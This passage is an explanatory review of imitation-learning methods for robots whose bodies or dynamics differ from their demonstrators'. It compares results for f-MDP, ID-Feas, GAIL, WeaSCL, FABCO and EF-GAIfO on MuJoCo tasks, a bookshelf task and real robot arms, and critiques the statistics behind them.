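| Task | GAIL | SAIL | ID-Feas | f-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 31 ± 24 | −3 ± 28 | 48 ± 39 | 74 ± 20 |
| Walker2d | 261 ± 6 | 19 ± 30 | 227 ± 24 | 3144 ± 24 |
| HalfCheetah | 2444 ± 441 | −603 ± 390 | 2594 ± 509 | 2831 ± 293 |
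| Hopper | 3010 ± 362 | −7 ± 11 | 1916 ± 750 | 3330 ± 115 |

The strongest result by far is on Walker2d, where only the f-MDP imitator learned to walk well. Its return was about the same as the demonstrators' average of 3098, and it did just as well with a fifth of the recordings, which left 10 from each similar demonstrator.

Elsewhere the advantage is smaller and often uncertain. For each setting, Cao and colleagues report the highest p-value against any rival. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The lead over ID-Feas is not significant in three of the six settings: Swimmer (0.116), the first HalfCheetah setting (0.188) and the second Walker2d setting (0.297). It is significant in the second HalfCheetah setting (0.0037), but that setting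 has the doubtful parameters.

The tests also appear to be one-sided, so they check only whether the new method is better, not whether the two methods differ in either direction. For Swimmer, the printed averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.11 with a one-sided test and about 0.22 with a two-sided one. On Hopper, the reported p-value for the lead over GAIL is 0.026. A two-sided test would roughly double it to about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Five runs per method are too few to tell whether differences of this size are real.

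The results for ID-Feas support the decision to drop the inverse dynamics model. On Hopper, ID-Feas scored more than 1,000 points below plain GAIL, so filtering with an inaccurate score was worse than not filtering. It also scored slightly below GAIL on Walker2d, where both failed. These are the two tasks in which the robot can fall over. A robot moving at random soon falls, so its data would contain little upright walking or hopping, which may be why the model did badly.

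Cao and colleagues also tested dynamics cycle-consistency (DCC), which learns to translate one robot's states and actions into another's, on Swimmer. Its return was 5, compared with 31 for GAIL and 75 for the f-MDP method. The test was unfair to DCC, which needs random movements from both robots. The demonstrators' environments were not available in this problem, so Cao and colleagues gave it the demonstrations instead. In another Swimmer task in the thesis, transferring a policy between bodies with three and four links, DCC reached 53, compared with 126 for an optimal policy.

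### The bookshelf test

The second paper also uses the bookshelf task, in simulation and on a real Franka Panda arm. Each collection had 43 demonstrations from the 7-DoF arm and 5 from the 3-DoF arm, which was the imitator.

Here, Cao and colleagues replaced GAIL in the final stage of training with a generative network, which they trained on the highly scored transitions to predict where the gripper should go next. They then used inverse kinematics, a geometric calculation, to find the joint movements that would take it there.

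The score for each attempt was

$$r = -s - 10000h + 5000g$$

where $s$ is the number of steps, $h$ is 1 if the arm hit anything and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is 1 if it reached the goal and 0 otherwise. Over 100 trials, the f-MDP method had a higher average return and success rate than GAIL, SAIL and ID-Feas, both in simulation and on the real arm. All the p-values were below one in a million.

The returns still varied widely, at 2746 ± 2712 on the real arm and 2127 ± 5053 in simulation. The demonstrations' returns were much more consistent, at 2531 ± 362 and 1823 ± 110 respectively. The penalty for a collision is twice the reward for reaching the goal, so a few collisions could produce spreads this wide. For a robot working near fragile objects, how often it collides matters more than its average return.

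The very small p-values also need careful interpretation. If all 100 trials used one trained policy, they show that this policy was better than its rivals, but not that retraining would produce an equally good one. As in the first paper, there is no comparison with an imitator trained only on its own arm's demonstrations, so the result doesn't show how much the policy learned from the other 43.

### A less favourable re-test

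A year later, Cao co-authored a paper in which the f-MDP method did much worse. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations*, used it as a baseline for a new method. They again had four demonstrators for each MuJoCo task, but with different physical settings and proportions. These are the returns for the mixtures in their main experiments:

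| Task | Recordings from the four demonstrators | GAIL | ID-Feas | f-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10, 10, 250, 250 | 1083 ± 244 | 908 ± 191 | 1040 ± 760 |
| Walker2d | 25, 50, 50, 50 | 318 ± 290 | 1688 ± 218 | 283 ± 190 |
| HalfCheetah | 100, 100, 250, 250 | 2201 ± 502 | −327 ± 119 | 1613 ± 409 |

The f-MDP method was no better than plain GAIL on Hopper and Walker2d, and worse on HalfCheetah. In the three other HalfCheetah mixtures that Qiu and colleagues tried, it scored between 247 and 404, while GAIL scored above 2,300. ID-Feas, which the f-MDP was meant to improve on, scored higher than it in those three mixtures and much higher in the Walker2d mixture above.

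The two papers do not strictly contradict each other, because the re-test changed more than the physics. Qiu and colleagues treat the recordings as an unlabelled mixture and blame the poor results mainly on making one policy follow them all, whereas the 2021 experiments used a separate policy for each demonstrator. If they are right, the strong Walker2d result of 2021 depended on knowing which robot made each recording.

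## What do the two methods leave unsolved, and how have later methods dealt with it?

Both feasibility scores measure the distance between the imitator's states and the demonstrator's, so the two robots' states must have the same representation. Neither score can compare a four-legged robot with a five-legged one, because their states contain different numbers of joint angles.

### Robots that do not share states

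Cao's thesis deals with this case using weakly supervised correspondence learning (WeaSCL), which learns three functions that translate between the robots. $\Phi$ turns a state of robot 1 into a state of robot 2, $H_1$ does the same for actions, and $H_2$ turns robot 2's actions back into robot 1's. To use a policy trained for robot 2, robot 1 translates its own state with $\Phi$, gives the result to the policy, and translates the policy's action back with $H_2$.

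A correct translation has to satisfy

$$\Phi\big(T_1(s_1, a_1)\big) = T_2\big(\Phi(s_1), H_1(s_1, a_1)\big)$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ give each robot's next state. Acting and then translating must lead to the same state as translating and then acting.

WeaSCL extends dynamics cycle-consistency (DCC), the translation method that did badly on Swimmer in the second paper. DCC learns from unpaired recordings of the two robots. It penalises translations that break the equation above, but checks only one step at a time, so small errors add up over a long movement. It can also learn a translation that is consistent but wrong. For example, if both robots' recordings include left and right turns, a translation that swaps left and right may satisfy the equation perfectly.

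WeaSCL checks the equation over several steps, which reduces the first problem. For the second, it uses labels that rate how similar two states are in one respect, such as location. A person can easily judge whether a four-legged and a five-legged robot are in the same place, but not whether all their joints correspond. A network learns to predict these ratings, and training favours translations that the network rates as similar to the original states.

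The table gives the average return of the translated policies. "Multi-step DCC" is the best result for DCC with the longer check but no labels.

| Task | Difference between the robots | DCC | Multi-step DCC | WeaSCL | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 or 3 legs | 659 | 1251 | 1455 | 4381 |
| Swimmer | 3 or 4 links | 53 | 72 | 86 | 126 |
| Ant | 4 or 5 legs | 448 | 942 | 971 | 992 |
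| Walker2d | Friction of 0.9 or 19.9 | 375 | 800 | 1053 | 1632 |
| Hopper | Gravity of 9.8 or 0.5 | 26 | 277 | 326 | 1953 |

WeaSCL did best on every task, but it came close to an optimal policy only on Ant. On that task, using the labels with only the one-step check worked just as well, at 969, and the longer check without labels was not far behind. On HalfCheetah, WeaSCL reached a third of the optimal return. In Walker2d and Hopper, the robots differ only in their physics and already share their states, so those two results do not test translation between bodies. On Hopper, the policy scored 270 without any translation. The labels in these two tasks were also not easy to obtain, because Cao computed them from returns, which require a reward function.

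Translation does not replace a feasibility score. Qiu and colleagues point out that methods of this kind assume a one-to-one match between the two robots' states and actions, and a 7-DoF arm and a 3-DoF arm have no such match. WeaSCL would still translate the path around the books into some movement of the 3-DoF arm, without warning that the original path has no counterpart.

### Demonstrators who behave differently

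Qiu and colleagues object that the f-MDP makes one policy follow demonstrators who behave differently, and that it is slow to train. It compares the imitator with the recording step by step, so the imitator cannot properly practise step 50 until it has learned to follow the first 49.

The method from Qiu and colleagues first sorts the demonstrations into clusters of similar behaviour. It cuts two pieces of 15 or 20 steps from each demonstration, and a recurrent neural network turns each piece into a list of numbers. Contrastive learning then trains the network to bring the lists from the same demonstration closer together and push those from different demonstrations apart. At the same time, the algorithm assigns every piece to the nearest of $K$ cluster centres and pulls its list toward that centre. They used 5 clusters for the MuJoCo tasks and 10 for the others. Too few clusters made the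 results worse and less stable, while extra ones mainly added computation.

The method then runs GAIL separately in each cluster and keeps each discriminator. A demonstrated transition's score is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it came from the imitator. A transition the imitator cannot make should score close to 0, because the imitator never produces one like it. A final round of GAIL trains one policy on the whole collection, sampling each transition in proportion to its score.

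Qiu and colleagues interpret a score close to 1 as a sign that the imitator can make the transition, which is not quite right. Suppose a transition makes up a share $d$ of the demonstrations in a cluster and a share $i$ of the imitator's own movements. The ideal discriminator then outputs

$$D^* = \frac{i}{i + d}$$

If the imitator matches the demonstrations perfectly, $i = d$ and the score is 1/2 rather than 1. This is harmless in itself, because sampling depends only on relative scores and impossible transitions still get 0. But a score close to 1 means that the imitator makes the transition far more often than the demonstrators did, so the method gives more weight to transitions that the imitator overuses than to those it has learned exactly.

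Scoring single transitions can save the useful parts of a partly infeasible recording, but it can also keep the feasible beginning of a route that the imitator cannot finish.

The new method still performs much better than the earlier ones. In the main mixtures, its returns were 3113 on Hopper, 2077 on Walker2d and 3246 on HalfCheetah, while the best rival in each task reached 1083, 1703 and 2201. It also performed well as the number of unhelpful recordings grew. When Qiu and colleagues went from equal numbers of Hopper recordings from all four demonstrators to 50 times as many from the two dissimilar ones, GAIL's return fell from 2926 to 739, while the new method's fell only from 3259 to 2890.

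These experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from clustering. Qiu and colleagues removed the clustering step only in a driving task, where performance dropped. They never ran the f-MDP separately within each cluster, where it might also have done well.

They tested the first 2021 paper's idea of training the inverse dynamics model on data from a rough policy instead of random movement. This raised the return in only 7 of the 14 mixtures, so unsuitable training data was probably not that method's only problem.

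The new method has to train a GAIL policy for every cluster, which Qiu and colleagues say may take too much computation with hundreds of clusters. They also assume that the demonstrations are optimal for the imitator, which may not be true when its dynamics differ from the demonstrators'.

### An imitator that could do better

Suppose the owner in the bookshelf example upgrades from a 3-DoF arm to a 7-DoF arm. The new arm can follow every old recording, so all of them are feasible. But it will learn to go over the books even if going around them is quicker. The first method's optimality score would not help, because it compares demonstrations only with each other. Cao acknowledges in the thesis that the imitator learns a suboptimal policy when the useful demonstrations do not contain enough information for an optimal one.

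*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) addresses a version of this problem in which a person demonstrates the task with a clumsy control. A joystick that moves an arm along one axis at a time produces slow, jerky demonstrations, although the arm can move along all axes at once. Li and colleagues cite neither of the 2021 papers. They assume that the robot can do everything the demonstrator could, so they don't need a feasibility score.

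Their method uses the demonstrations to measure progress toward the goal and lets the robot find its own route. A network $f$ learns to assign the value $\delta^{T-t}$ to the state at step $t$ of a $T$-step demonstration, where $\delta$ is slightly below 1, so the value rises toward 1 as the demonstration approaches the goal. The reward for a step is the increase in this value, $f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)$.

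An earlier method with the same reward trained the network to give low values to states that the robot visited outside the demonstrations, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead get better values along the robot's own path by interpolating between reliable states on it. To find those states, they run the network several times with random parts switched off and treat a state as reliable if the outputs agree about as well as they do on demonstrated states.

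For example, the robot might leave the demonstrated route 20 steps from the goal, take a 4-step shortcut, and rejoin the route 10 steps from the goal. The three states in between get the values for 17.5, 15 and 12.5 steps from the goal, so each step of the shortcut counts as 2.5 demonstrated steps. Early in training, when the network is less accurate, the method replaces most of these interpolated values with zero. Without this precaution, the robot failed to learn a simulated picking task.

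In a grid where the demonstrator could not move diagonally, the demonstration took 32 steps and the best diagonal route took 24. The new method averaged 25.2 steps, and no other method beat the demonstrator. In a maze where the demonstrator's acceleration was limited to a tenth of the robot's, demonstrations averaged 264 steps. The new method took about 103, but the earlier progress-based method took 113, so most of the gain came from rewarding progress rather than from interpolation.

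Li and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation on 550 joystick demonstrations and ran it on a real arm to pick up a cube. The policy took 12 seconds, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning, which is about eight times faster, although they describe it as ten. They report no success rate for the real arm.

The method needs a task with a clear end state. It also has no protection against infeasible demonstrations. If some recordings showed routes the robot could not complete, the progress reward could lead it along those routes until it got stuck.

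### Helping people give better demonstrations

Cao's methods score demonstrations that already exist. People who are still recording demonstrations can also use scores to see what to change. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2025) cite both 2021 papers in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* and object that scoring only afterwards may leave a collection full of demonstrations the robot cannot follow. In their method, FABCO, a person performs the task with a handheld copy of the robot's gripper while cameras track the copy's position and angle.

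FABCO uses two learned models. An inverse dynamics model chooses an action for each recorded step, and a forward model predicts the pose that this action would really produce. The further the predicted pose $\tilde{p}_{t+1}$ is from the recorded pose $p_{t+1}$, the lower the feasibility, which in simplified form is

$$f_t = \exp\left(-\frac{|\tilde{p}_{t+1} - p_{t+1}|}{\sigma}\right)$$

Unlike the first 2021 method, FABCO starts each prediction from the recorded pose, so errors do not build up along the path. After each demonstration, the person sees the path coloured by feasibility and can adjust the next attempt. Policy training also gives more weight to the feasible steps.

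In the first study, four people demonstrated how to insert a pipette into a vial. The robot succeeded in 93% of trials on average with both feedback and weighting, 85% with feedback alone, 63% with weighting alone and 47% with neither. One participant's demonstrations worked well even without feedback.

The follow-up, *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), had 15 participants and added a handle that vibrates during infeasible movements. These are the robot's success rates:

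| Task | No feedback or weighting | Colours | Vibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 0% | 78% | 66% | 90% |
| Tracing a circle | 26.7% | 60% | 80% | 88% |

The paper's headline claim of a more than 3.2-fold improvement matches the circle task, where 88% is 3.3 times 26.7%. The peg task has no such ratio because its baseline is zero.

Better demonstrations account for almost all of this improvement. When the robot learned from all the demonstrations recorded with both kinds of feedback, removing the weighting lowered its success rate only from 90% to 88% on the peg task and did not change it on the circle task. Weighting helped more when the robot learned from only the first half of these demonstrations, raising success from 32% to 76% on the peg task and from 36% to 64% on the circle task. This could be because there were fewer demonstrations or because people were still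 learning to move in ways the robot could follow, and the test does not separate the two effects.

Practice may explain part of the benefit, because every participant gave demonstrations without feedback before giving any with it. Practice is unlikely to explain all of the benefit, because in the pipette study feasibility stayed low throughout the 50 demonstrations without feedback but rose over the 50 with it.

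The peg task also shows that feasible demonstrations are not enough to guarantee a successful policy. Of the three kinds of feedback, vibration by itself produced the most feasible demonstrations but the least successful policies, probably because people's movements varied more.

### Updating the score during training

The scores in both 2021 papers stay fixed once the final stage of imitation begins, even though the imitator may then learn movements it could not manage before. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) update the score throughout training in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*. They cite the second of the 2021 papers but not the first.

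Their method, EF-GAIfO, adds a third network to the state-only form of GAIL. This network compresses and then reconstructs the transitions that the robot has made itself. It reconstructs familiar kinds of movement well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error $e$ on a demonstrated transition indicates how far that transition is from the robot's experience. The feasibility weight is

$$w = \frac{\tau_{\text{high}} - e}{\tau_{\text{high}} - \tau_{\text{low}}}$$

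limited to the range from 0 to 1. The discriminator gives each demonstrated transition this weight, and the policy, discriminator and reconstruction network all continue to learn together. No separate practice stage or inverse dynamics model is necessary.

The network may treat a movement as infeasible only because the robot has not tried it yet. In a test with a simulated moving point, all demonstrations had low average weights early in training. Feasible ones rose from 0.14 after 100 rounds to 0.92 after 3,000, while infeasible ones rose from 0.02 to 0.14.

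The weights are also relative, because Takebayashi and colleagues set the two thresholds from the errors on the demonstrations themselves and loosen them as training goes on. So the weights, like the f-MDP score, may not show when every demonstration in a collection is infeasible.

In the moving-point test, half of the demonstrations were too fast for the point to copy. EF-GAIfO reached the goal in 90% of attempts, compared with 15% for the same method without weights. In a second version with five different paths, only two of them feasible, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 100% of attempts and the unweighted method in 50%. The task penalized the unweighted method heavily because an attempt ended as soon as the policy exceeded the speed limit. A real robot commanded to move too fast might only fall behind.

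The more realistic test used a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot that had to walk to an object and pick it up with a gripper. People recorded 30 demonstrations by hand and deliberately included fast movements and steep tilts that would be difficult for the robot. In simulation, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials, depending on the object's position, and the unweighted method in 35% to 42%. On the real robot, with ten trials for each position, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 70% to 80% and the unweighted method in 10% to 20%. Takebayashi and colleagues also tested a method that weights demonstrations by quality, and in most settings it did no better than the unweighted one. They did not compare EF-GAIfO with either of Cao's feasibility scores.

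EF-GAIfO mainly measures what the robot's body can do, but its developers note that feasibility also depends on terrain, obstacles and the position of objects. For instance, if the recorded states left out the books on a shelf, the method could give a high weight to a sweeping movement that a robot arm had often made in open space, even with the books in the way.
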